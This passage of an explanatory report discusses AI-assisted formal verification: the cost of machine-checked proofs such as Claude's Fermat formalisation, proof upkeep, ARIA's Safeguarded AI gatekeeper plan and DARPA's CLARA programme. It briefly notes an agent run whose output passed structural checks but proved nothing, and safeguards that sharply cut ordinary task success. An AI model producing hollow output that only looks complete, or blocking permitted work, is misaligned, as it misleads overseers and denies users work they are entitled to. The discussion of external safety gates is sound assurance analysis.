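At the algebraic geometry library's rate of 2,100 lines per page, a ten-page control paper would become roughly 21,000 lines. Tekriwal and colleagues, working without AI, wrote about 1,800 lines per person-month for their theorem about malicious nodes. At that pace, the control paper would take one person about a year. At the seL4 team's pace of about 830 lines per person-month, it would take about two years.

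In the Fermat project, Claude generated about 460 output tokens per line of the finished proof. At that rate, 21,000 lines would take about 10 million tokens, or \$250 at the assumed price. This estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, because the figures come from algebra and number theory, and a missing library theorem could require more work than the paper itself. But even \$2,500 is less than an engineer typically earns in a month, so generating the proof is probably no longer the main expense.

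### Which stages have become cheap

Suppose an engineer wants to formalise a theorem that a controller brings an inverted pendulum upright from any starting state in a given region. The engineer first has to define a run, the upright position and the region. AI can propose these definitions in minutes, and a person can approve familiar ones quickly, as the mathematician working with Lea did.

Definitions that other projects can reuse take more thought. The Fermat proof used narrow definitions, which mostly avoided this work. According to an assessment by Claude that Anthropic published, the proof covers only special cases of several famous theorems, and its documentation warns against citing these cases as formalisations of the general results.

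Drafting the formal statement now takes little work if the library already has the necessary concepts. Mathlib has the derivatives, sines and cosines needed for the pendulum, but in other fields the concepts may be missing. According to the Xena Project, a Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, proposed in November 2026 relied on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib.

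The pendulum proof also needs a theorem showing that runs last forever, which Mathlib lacked in general form. AI has made such gaps much less work to fill. Claude built many of the objects that Mathlib lacked for the Fermat proof. Taylor's colleague David Muñoz-Lahoz used AI to put the core theory of Banach lattices, a topic in analysis, into a reusable library within two months, with an expert in charge of the project.

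Without supervision, a gap in Mathlib can lead to output that passes every structural check but establishes nothing mathematically. Patel and colleagues cite a run of another system, LeanMarathon, in which this happened because Mathlib lacked the necessary theory.

Many theorems now take little time or money to prove. In three days, Anthropic's researchers used three consumer subscriptions to formalise Vinogradov's theorem, which states that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. Failed attempts waste computing time but do little other harm, because Lean rejects them. The search can still fail on small control problems, as it did for the 24 systems that LLM2Cert couldn't verify.

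Reviewing the statement still takes a lot of work, because a person has to understand every definition it uses. The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem is easy to review, since it mentions only whole numbers, powers and addition. The classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, is much harder. Axiom Math has formalised it, and the Xena Project blog counts about 5,600 lines of essential definitions behind the statement. Buzzard, who runs the blog, had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups.

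Buzzard thinks the proof by Axiom Math's system is the best evidence that this statement is right. If a definition described the wrong group, the correct group would be missing from the list, and the theorem would probably be false. The same reasoning doesn't work for many safety claims. If the engineer accidentally defines "upright" to include a pole lying on its side, the pendulum theorem becomes easier to prove.

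Hickey's method reduces how much a reader has to read. Along with each theorem, the agents supply a simpler statement and a Lean proof that the theorem implies it. For the pendulum, the simpler statement might be "from these starting angles, the pole is within 1 degree of upright after 10 seconds". A reader who understands only the simpler statement may underestimate what the theorem proves, but won't overestimate it. The reader still has to decide whether the simpler statement is strong enough.

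Many mathematicians seem to prefer to direct the overall strategy of a formalisation and delegate the mechanical work. Patel and colleagues cite a survey of students and researchers in which two thirds wanted this arrangement and 81.7 per cent wanted full or partial control over formalisation.

### Long proofs and upkeep

A long proof is harder to learn from, repair and reuse, though its statement is no harder to review. Aryal found that 40 per cent of OpenAI's proofs would be shorter without their intermediate claims, compared with 13 per cent of Mathlib's. Much of the extra length has a harmless cause, since OpenAI's proofs call automated tactics more often, and these generate long proof terms.

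The prose version may not help either, because it may describe a different proof. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that OpenAI's paper on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow didn't match the Lean code released with it. Hansen thinks the code solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. A reviewer who read only the paper would therefore have learned little about the proof that Lean checked.

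Claude's assessment of its Fermat proof gives unusually detailed figures on upkeep. Updating from Lean 4.30 to 4.33, with the matching version of Mathlib, changed 26 per cent of the 29,511 main proof files, and 19 per cent needed individual repairs. A complete build takes almost six hours on a 96-core machine.

About a fifth of the lines in the proof files duplicate code from elsewhere in the project, and one basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. The agents proved each theorem in isolation, so they often wrote the same lemma again. Keeping the proofs separate helped the agents work in parallel, but anyone who wants to improve that basic lemma now has to find and edit hundreds of copies.

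Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, argue that AI-generated proof code may have little lasting value. In February, the company Math, Inc. used AI to formalise a result on packing spheres in higher dimensions, which another team was already working on. That team found it easier to write its own code, still with plenty of help from AI, than to clean up the company's. Nobody seriously doubted the sphere-packing theorem or Fermat's Last Theorem, so Avigad and colleagues think formalising them is useful only if people can build on the code.

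This objection is weaker for a safety claim about a new controller, because the truth of the claim is in doubt. An ugly proof that nobody reuses can still show that the claim follows from the model. The objection does apply to the libraries these proofs depend on. If every company generates its own theory of differential equations, an assessor has to review a new set of definitions for each company.

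A shared library avoids this, but somebody has to review each addition. In mid-2026 Mathlib had more than 2,600 proposed changes waiting. The project requires contributors to understand any AI-written code they submit.

A team can postpone some upkeep by freezing its versions of Lean and Mathlib, though it should still recheck the proof with current kernels. Freezing versions doesn't help when the controller changes. If the new controller uses a different force, the old theorem is still true but describes a device the company no longer sells. Lea can have agents repair the proofs that such a change breaks. If agents can regenerate proofs this easily, messy proofs are less of a burden, and the team can concentrate on maintaining the definitions and statements, which people have to review again after every change.

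### ARIA's revised programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has redesigned its Safeguarded AI programme around this change. The original plan, published in early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through a "gatekeeper", a framework for verifying its safety.

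In *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA's revised programme thesis of May 2026, Ammann gives two reasons for changing course. AI had progressed faster than ARIA expected, so the agency moved £18 million from fine-tuning machine-learning models to building tools for formal verification. Timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had also become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, for example through secure software and safer infrastructure, and is starting with cybersecurity.

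ARIA's proposed tools would let large numbers of AI agents write models, specifications and proofs. Ammann, the programme director, argues that today's proof software was designed for people, who work more slowly and in smaller numbers. ARIA wants to replace text files with a database that stores definitions and proofs as structured objects. Each agent would work on its own copy, and the database could require a proof before accepting a change. A shared database might also have prevented some of the duplication in the Fermat proof.

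Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions as AI takes over the proving. ARIA is therefore also funding tools that help people write and audit these, for example by finding edge cases and hidden assumptions. Other tools would compare a running system with its model and report anomalies, much as the room controller could monitor its disturbances.

The Fermat project, completed three months later, supports ARIA's bet that fleets of agents can produce very large proofs. It doesn't test whether a small team can audit specifications as fast as the agents work, because the agents had a single goal that people could state in one line. A specification for a power grid would need many requirements, and the people affected might disagree about how much risk is acceptable. ARIA has a separate line of research on how to settle such disagreements and how a regulator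 could rely on a company's proof. The regulator would need good reason to believe that the proof is about the system the company actually runs.

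## What DARPA's CLARA programme asks of a verified system

DARPA's CLARA programme (Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering) also funds proofs, but its goal is AI systems that supply a proof with each answer. According to DARPA's *CLARA* (2026), the programme aims to integrate machine learning tightly with automated reasoning (AR), DARPA's name for AI techniques that draw conclusions by logical inference. Machine learning would provide speed and flexibility, and AR the proofs.

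DARPA published its call for proposals on 10 February 2026. Teams in Technical Area 1 develop new ways to combine the two kinds of AI, and teams in Technical Area 2 build a software library that makes the results work together. No organisation can win awards in both. *DARPA seeks high-assurance artificial intelligence proposals under CLARA program*, in Military & Aerospace Electronics, lists a 15-month first phase and an optional 9-month second phase. Each team can receive up to \$2 million in total.

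In an amendment to the call, DARPA (2026) extended the deadline to 17 April and moved the planned start to 22 June. On that schedule, Phase 1 would end in September 2027 and Phase 2 in June 2028. In May 2026, DARPA's programme page listed no winning teams.

CLARA requires the software to be open source, so outsiders should be able to inspect the programs that produce the proofs. Almeida (2026), in *DARPA Is Funding AI You Can Actually Prove Works*, adds that DARPA prefers the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use.

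### A proof for each answer

DARPA defines assurance as "verifiability with strong explainability to humans", based on automated proofs and vetted logical building blocks, according to Intelligence Community News' *DARPA seeks CLARA concepts*. In the slides *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)*, the programme's manager, Grosof (2026), defines verifiability as automatically checking the system's outputs, such as "this loan breaks the rules", by proving them. A safety theorem in Lean or Coq, by contrast, is usually proved about the system itself before it runs, and covers every run.

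Grosof prefers to use logic programs, which are sets of if-then rules from which a computer derives answers, along with the chain of rules that led to each one. The example below is in Prolog, the best-known language for such programs. It expresses a simplified banking rule that bars a bank from lending more than a tenth of its capital to a company under the same ownership, unless cash secures the loan.

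```prolog
% rules
breach(L) :- affiliate_loan(L), over_limit(L), \+ exempt(L).
affiliate_loan(L) :- lender(L, B), borrower(L, C),
                     controls(P, B), controls(P, C).
over_limit(L) :- lender(L, B), amount(L, A), capital(B, K), A > K / 10.
exempt(L) :- secured_by_cash(L).
```

% facts, with amounts in millions
lender(loan7, northbank).
borrower(loan7, leaseco).
controls(holdco, northbank).
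controls(holdco, leaseco).
amount(loan7, 12).
capital(northbank, 100).
secured_by_cash(loan3).
```

The symbol `:-` means "if", a comma means "and", and capital letters stand for anything that fits. The symbol `\+` means "the program cannot show that". Asked whether `loan7` is a breach, Prolog answers yes. Prolog itself prints only the answer, but a system that records the rules it used can attach this proof:

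```text
loan7 is a breach, because
    it is a loan to an affiliate, because
        northbank lent it to leaseco            (facts)
        holdco controls northbank               (fact)
        holdco controls leaseco                 (fact)
    it is over the limit, because
        12 is more than a tenth of 100          (facts, arithmetic)
    nothing shows that it is exempt
```

A compliance officer who knows that Holdco sold Leaseco last month can find the incorrect line and fix it. Grosof counts this kind of editing as part of explainability.

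The last line of the proof depends on missing information, unlike the others. The program found no fact showing that the loan is secured by cash, so it concluded that the loan isn't exempt, although such security might exist. Adding the fact `secured_by_cash(loan7)` makes the program withdraw its conclusion. DARPA describes this as "defeasibility" in its call for CODORD, a related programme about reasoning with obligations and permissions, and values it because people can write rules and their exceptions separately.

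A Lean author would have to prove that the loan isn't exempt or assume it as an explicit hypothesis, and no fact added later could undo the theorem. The logic program's approach is more convenient for regulations, which tend to have many exceptions. But if a clerk forgot to record the cash, the program will report that the bank is in breach and output a proof in which every step follows the rules.

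### The Regulation W pilot

Grosof's precedent for such explanations is a 2013–2014 pilot on a real version of this rule, the US Federal Reserve's Regulation W, which limits dealings between a bank and its affiliates. *Automated Decision Support for Financial Regulatory/Policy Compliance, using Textual Rulelog*, by Grosof, Bloomfield and colleagues, describes how people translated the regulation and a bank's own policies from English into a logic language called Rulelog. The software could then answer questions about compliance.

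Coherent Knowledge, which supplied the software, lists Wells Fargo, the research institute SRI International and a financial industry association among its partners. The pilot also used a shared vocabulary of financial terms, similar to the fixed table proposed for the trading guardrails described earlier.

Grosof's slides describe the pilot's software as about 1,000 times faster and 1,000,000 times cheaper than the essentially manual practice of 2015, with about a hundredth of the false alarms. The cost figure covers each additional decision but not the work of encoding the regulation. The slides don't describe how the false alarms were measured. Grosof also had a stake in the result, because he was both the pilot's technical lead and chief executive of Coherent Knowledge, according to the company's *Demo*.

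The pilot is good evidence that a logic program can apply a complicated regulation and show its reasons. It is weaker evidence for CLARA's main idea, because the program reasoned from rules that people wrote, and DARPA wants the same kind of explanation from systems that learn. In its answers to applicants' questions, DARPA (2026) tells teams not to assume they will be given the rules, since learning rules from data is part of the programme.

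### Reasoning inside the learning system

DARPA criticises AI companies for "tacking" reasoning tools onto a language model. In these systems, a learned model often sends requests to an outside reasoning system. DARPA says the most important difference is that it wants the model's own training and inference (producing answers once trained) to be based on logic.

By this test, LeanGuard's policy checks and LLM2Cert's solvers are both tacked on, because neither changes how the model arrives at its proposals.

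Grosof cites DeepProbLog as an example of closer integration. It connects a neural network to a logic program whose rules can carry probabilities. A standard exercise for it is to add two handwritten digits. The network reads each image, and a rule says that the answer is the sum of the two digits. Suppose the network gives these probabilities:

| Image | First possibility | Second possibility |
|---|---|---|
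| Left | 3, with probability 0.9 | 8, with probability 0.1 |
| Right | 5, with probability 0.8 | 6, with probability 0.2 |

If the readings are independent, the sum is 8 with probability $0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72$. Suppose the training data give the correct sum, 8, but don't label the digits. The only pair that produces 8 here is 3 and 5, so the rule lets training adjust the network to make both readings more likely.

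Grosof also mentions turning the rules into matrices, which neural networks use to compute. For a rule with two conditions, each condition can have weight ½, and the program draws the conclusion when the weights of the true conditions total 1. Multiplying by the matrix repeatedly carries out a chain of such steps.

In the digit example, the proof shows how the sum follows from the two readings, but not that the left image is a 3. Building logic into the training may help the network read digits more accurately, but someone still has to test its accuracy.

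DARPA is right that an outside check has limits. LeanGuard, for example, didn't check what the agent told customers. A system that reasons with explicit rules might be able to justify more of what it tells people.

A tacked-on check can give more than "weak assurance", however. A small gate outside the model is easier to verify than the model, and if every action has to pass through the gate, its guarantee holds however badly the model behaves. Moving the reasoning inside the model gives up some of that separation. Grosof wants a rule such as "don't target if too close to a school bus" built into a targeting model, but a safety engineer might reasonably want it in a separate gate as well.

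The slides also cite two 2025 papers that question how well language models reason. Models have since written machine-checked proofs of famous theorems, so those papers are a poor guide to what models can do now. Their age matters less for assurance, because a user still has nothing to check when a capable model gives no reasons.

### The six metrics

DARPA will judge the work on six metrics, with an independent team checking the results:

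| Metric | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiability without loss of performance | Fully verifiable, with an error rate no higher than the state of the art | Same |
| Kinds of technique tightly combined | At least 2, including one of machine learning and one of AR | At least 3, including two of machine learning and one of AR |
| Computing time | Polynomial for inference | Polynomial for inference and training |
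| Reliability of the combined system | Better than the state of the art | Same |
| Training data needed for a new task | Not measured | Less than the state of the art |
| Integration, for the library teams | The library works with all the Technical Area 1 tools in test combinations | Same |

The verifiability metric is based on automatic proofs, and the slides list "sound, complete, approximation" beside it. In logic, a method is sound if everything it derives follows from the rules and facts, and complete if it can derive everything that follows. For the loan program, a sound method reports only breaches that the rules imply, and a complete one reports all of them. A method that approximates gives up some exactness, so its users need to know how much.

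The same metric includes an error rate, so a "fully verifiable" system can still be wrong. A proof guarantees that the answer follows from the rules and facts, but a rule may misstate the regulation and a network may misread an image. DARPA limits the error rate by comparing the system with the best existing one. A CLARA team whose safeguards sharply reduced success on ordinary tasks, as LeanGuard's did in one test, would very likely fail even if its proofs were sound.

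The proofs also have to be readable. Grosof asks for explanations in natural-deduction style, where each step applies one simple rule, much as a person would argue. They should be hierarchical, with an "unfolding expansion" of at most 10, which presumably means that a reader who opens a step to see the reasons for it finds no more than ten parts. The loan proof meets this limit, because its top line opens into three parts and none of those opens into more than three.

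This limits the width of a proof but not its depth. With ten parts at every level, a proof six levels deep can rest on a million basic steps. A reader can follow one doubtful point down to the facts but can't read everything. Meeting the limit also doesn't show that readers understand what they read. One applicant asked whether to plan for ethics review to evaluate explanations, and DARPA replied that it doesn't expect the teams to need it. That suggests the teams don't have to test their explanations on people, though the independent evaluators still might.

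For the second metric, DARPA counts kinds of technique. A convolutional neural network, which is common in image recognition, and a logic program would count as two, enough for Phase 1 but not Phase 2. Language models are allowed as a kind of neural network. Some techniques can be used for either reasoning or learning, so DARPA had to distinguish between these uses of Bayesian logic programs in its amendment.

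Teams also have to combine their tools with those of other teams at two hackathons. One sample scenario covers a chain of military tasks, from recognising and tracking a target to checking the rules of engagement and choosing a weapon. An applicant worried that teams would tailor their methods to the evaluators' scenarios. DARPA answered that hackathon performance is only part of one metric, and that teams choose their own application for most of the others. This reduces the risk of tailoring, but it also lets a team choose a task that suits its method. The independent evaluators therefore have to judge whether the existing systems chosen for comparison are the best.

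Reliability means that the whole system makes correct decisions, including in unusual cases. DARPA expects to measure it by the area under the ROC curve or something similar. In the loan example, this area is the probability that the system rates a randomly chosen loan that breaches the rule as more suspicious than a randomly chosen loan that doesn't, counting ties as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect system scores 1. So CLARA calls for proofs, but it also relies on testing to find out whether the answers are right.

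The training-data metric, which applies only in Phase 2, compares systems by how many examples they need to reach a given level of skill on a new task. DARPA allows users to add knowledge in forms other than examples. If the lending limit changes from a tenth of capital to a twentieth, a user of the loan program edits one number, while a purely learned classifier might need thousands of new examples.

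### Why DARPA insists on polynomial time

Computing time is polynomial if it grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. If the time grows with the cube of the input size, for example, doubling the input multiplies the time by 8, whereas if it grows exponentially, as $2^n$ for an input of $n$ items, adding just one item doubles the time.

Grosof illustrates the problem with 600 statements, each of which may be true or false. A general table of probabilities needs an entry for every combination, which makes $2^{600}$ entries, more than $10^{180}$. No computer could store it. Now suppose the statements fall into 60 groups of 10, and the groups are independent of one another. Each group needs a table of only $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ entries, so all the tables together have

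$$60 \times 2^{10} = 61{,}440$$

entries. To get the probability of any combination of all 600 statements, a program looks up one entry in each table and multiplies the 60 numbers.

Groups don't have to be completely independent for this to work. Another slide shows a textbook example of a Bayesian network, a diagram of which events directly influence which others. A burglary or an earthquake can set off an alarm, and two neighbours, John and Mary, may phone when they hear it. Five events have 32 combinations, but the network stores only 10 numbers because the neighbours react only to the alarm. The probability that there is a burglary but no earthquake, the alarm rings and both neighbours call is

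$$0.001 \times 0.998 \times 0.94 \times 0.90 \times 0.70 \approx 0.0006 .$$

The saving depends on the structure being right. Suppose two suppliers are in different groups and each fails to deliver with probability 0.01. Multiplying gives a probability of 0.0001 that both fail. If both ship through the same port and fail only when it closes, the true probability is 0.01, a hundred times higher. The program's result would be wrong, but it could still attach a valid proof of the calculation.

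An applicant pointed out that in practice the structure is often unknown, and asked whether learning it would bring back the enormous computation. DARPA replied that learning the structure is one of the programme's technical challenges but is not necessarily intractable. No known polynomial-time method always finds the best Bayesian network for a set of data, but a team may not need the best one.

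Logical reasoning can also take too long. Grosof's remedy is "bounded rationality", which means deliberately leaving some questions open. In a technique called Restraint, a program marks a statement "undefined" instead of continuing to work out whether it is true. This can keep a system fast, but it changes what "complete" can mean, because the system no longer settles everything the original rules imply. If the system can't say whether a school bus is near a target, the rules also have to specify what it should do without an answer.

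### Proofs with uncertain premises

Most learned models give scores or probabilities instead of a yes or no. One applicant asked what assurance means in that case, since a conclusion can be no better than the probabilities behind it. Many models are not well calibrated. In a well-calibrated model, about 90 per cent of the predictions given a probability of 90 per cent turn out to be correct.

DARPA's answer was that systems should give probabilities together with information about how reliable those probabilities are, such as upper and lower bounds. In the digit example, suppose the left image is a 3 with a probability between 0.85 and 0.95, and the right image is a 5 with a probability between 0.70 and 0.90. If the readings are independent, the probability that both are right lies between

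$$0.85 \times 0.70 = 0.595 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.95 \times 0.90 = 0.855 .$$

If nobody knows whether they are independent, the bounds widen to 0.55 and 0.90. A proof can establish either range, given the ranges for the two images, but the ranges for the images still have to come from testing the network on images like the ones it will see.

The same applicant asked how likely it must be that terrorists are using a school before a system could allow an attack with a school bus nearby. DARPA's answer gave no threshold. People have to set that threshold, and a logic program can then apply it consistently and show that it did.

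### Whether a theorem about a controller would qualify

The earlier theorem shows that the room stays within 1 degree of its target, with a factor of 0.9 and disturbances of at most 0.1. It would be strong evidence in a safety case, but on its own it would not meet CLARA's Phase 1 requirements.

The verified controller comes closest to CLARA's requirements on verifiability. Suppose the room is 0.5 degrees too warm, and the controller responds with a correction of −0.05. CLARA asks for a proof of that answer, while the theorem covers all steps at once. A short program could close this gap by inserting the current reading into the general argument to produce "the deviation is 0.5, so the next one is at most $0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.55$, which is below 1". Lean could check this automatically at every step. This would prove that the correction is safe, but not that it is the best one.

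Lean's kernel is designed to be sound. Completeness is harder, because no program can find a proof of every true statement about whole numbers, let alone every true statement Lean can express. Complete methods do exist for restricted sets of questions, such as systems of linear inequalities. A CLARA team using Lean would have to restrict its questions similarly or explain what its automation might miss.

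The explanation might also pass. The chain of inequalities in the Lean proof of `one_step` has four links, well below ten, and each cites a general theorem. Mathlib is a good example of "hierarchical, vetted logic building blocks". But a building manager can't read Lean, and a tactic such as `linarith` may produce a proof term that even an engineer can't follow. Somebody would have to build a tool that turns these proofs into readable steps.

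The kind of reasoning used in Lean and Coq is probably not an obstacle. Grosof's map of AR techniques includes higher-order classical logic, which is closely related to Lean's logic, along with propositional and first-order classical logic and several kinds of logic program. DARPA requires extra evidence for kinds of AR that its call doesn't list, and it told one applicant that it would judge certain borderline techniques case by case. Neither the slides nor the answers to applicants mention Lean or Coq, but Almeida includes automated theorem proving and type theory among the fields applicants might come from.

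The theorem doesn't meet the requirement on the number of techniques, because the room controller doesn't learn anything. Replacing the controller with a neural network and proving the same bound in Lean, as TorchLean's developers hope to do for larger networks, would probably not be enough either. DARPA wants logical reasoning to be part of how the model learns and answers, but the network would still compute its corrections without any logic, and the proof would be separate from it.

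Computing time is not a problem during operation, since the controller only multiplies and the proof already exists. But there is no general limit on how long it takes to find a new proof in Lean, so a system that had to search for one with each answer could easily fail the polynomial-time requirement. Filling in numbers in a fixed argument, as in the warm room example, avoids this.

The theorem doesn't cover the remaining metrics for Technical Area 1. An engineer would have to test the controller against the best existing one to show that it is more reliable. The amount of training data isn't a meaningful metric for a controller that isn't trained.

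### What the theorem adds

The braking vehicle example showed that a series of individually justified actions can still end badly. A theorem about all runs rules this out, but CLARA's metrics don't require one. A team could write a rule to prevent this, but would need a theorem about the rule to know that it works for every series of actions.

Lean's separate kernel is another advantage. In the slides, Grosof calls for automatic proofs but doesn't mention a separate checker. If the same reasoning program both derives an answer and checks its proof, a bug can affect both. A person can check the loan proof because it is short, but couldn't check one with a million steps.

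Teams in Technical Area 1 of CLARA must deliver, among other things, a theory of their method with guarantees about verifiability and computing time, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA researchers ask industry for high-assurance artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning*. A typical guarantee would be that whenever the program answers "breach", a breach follows from its rules and facts. This is a theorem about every possible set of rules and facts. A CLARA team could prove it in Lean, as LeanGuard's developers did with a theorem of this type, and a machine check would be just as useful for a new CLARA method.

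Neither kind of proof shows whether the rules match what their authors meant. But readable rules make it easier for compliance officers and doctors, few of whom will ever review a definition in Lean, to notice a mistake. This may be the best argument for CLARA's emphasis on explanation.

### expMath and PROVERS

Two other DARPA programmes are closer to the work described in earlier sections. One is expMath (Exponentiating Mathematics), which began in 2025 and aims to speed up research in pure mathematics with an AI "co-author". Its teams work on breaking large problems into useful lemmas and on translating between ordinary mathematical writing and formal languages such as Lean. A proof assistant can then check the lemmas the AI proposes. An expMath system could help prove a missing theorem about differential equations, but the programme aims to produce mathematics and doesn't require anyone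 to show that a theorem fits a physical device.

Formal verification of software has usually needed specialists. PROVERS (Pipelined Reasoning of Verifiers Enabling Robust Systems) funds tools that help ordinary software engineers write easier-to-verify code and repair its proofs when it changes. One of its teams, led by Collins Aerospace, builds on the verified operating system kernel seL4.

A machine-checked theorem about a controller would fit best in PROVERS, provided it was about the code that the controller runs. The engineers would then have to keep the proof valid for every new version of the code. A CLARA system also changes as it learns, but its developers don't have to maintain old proofs, because each new answer comes with its own proof.
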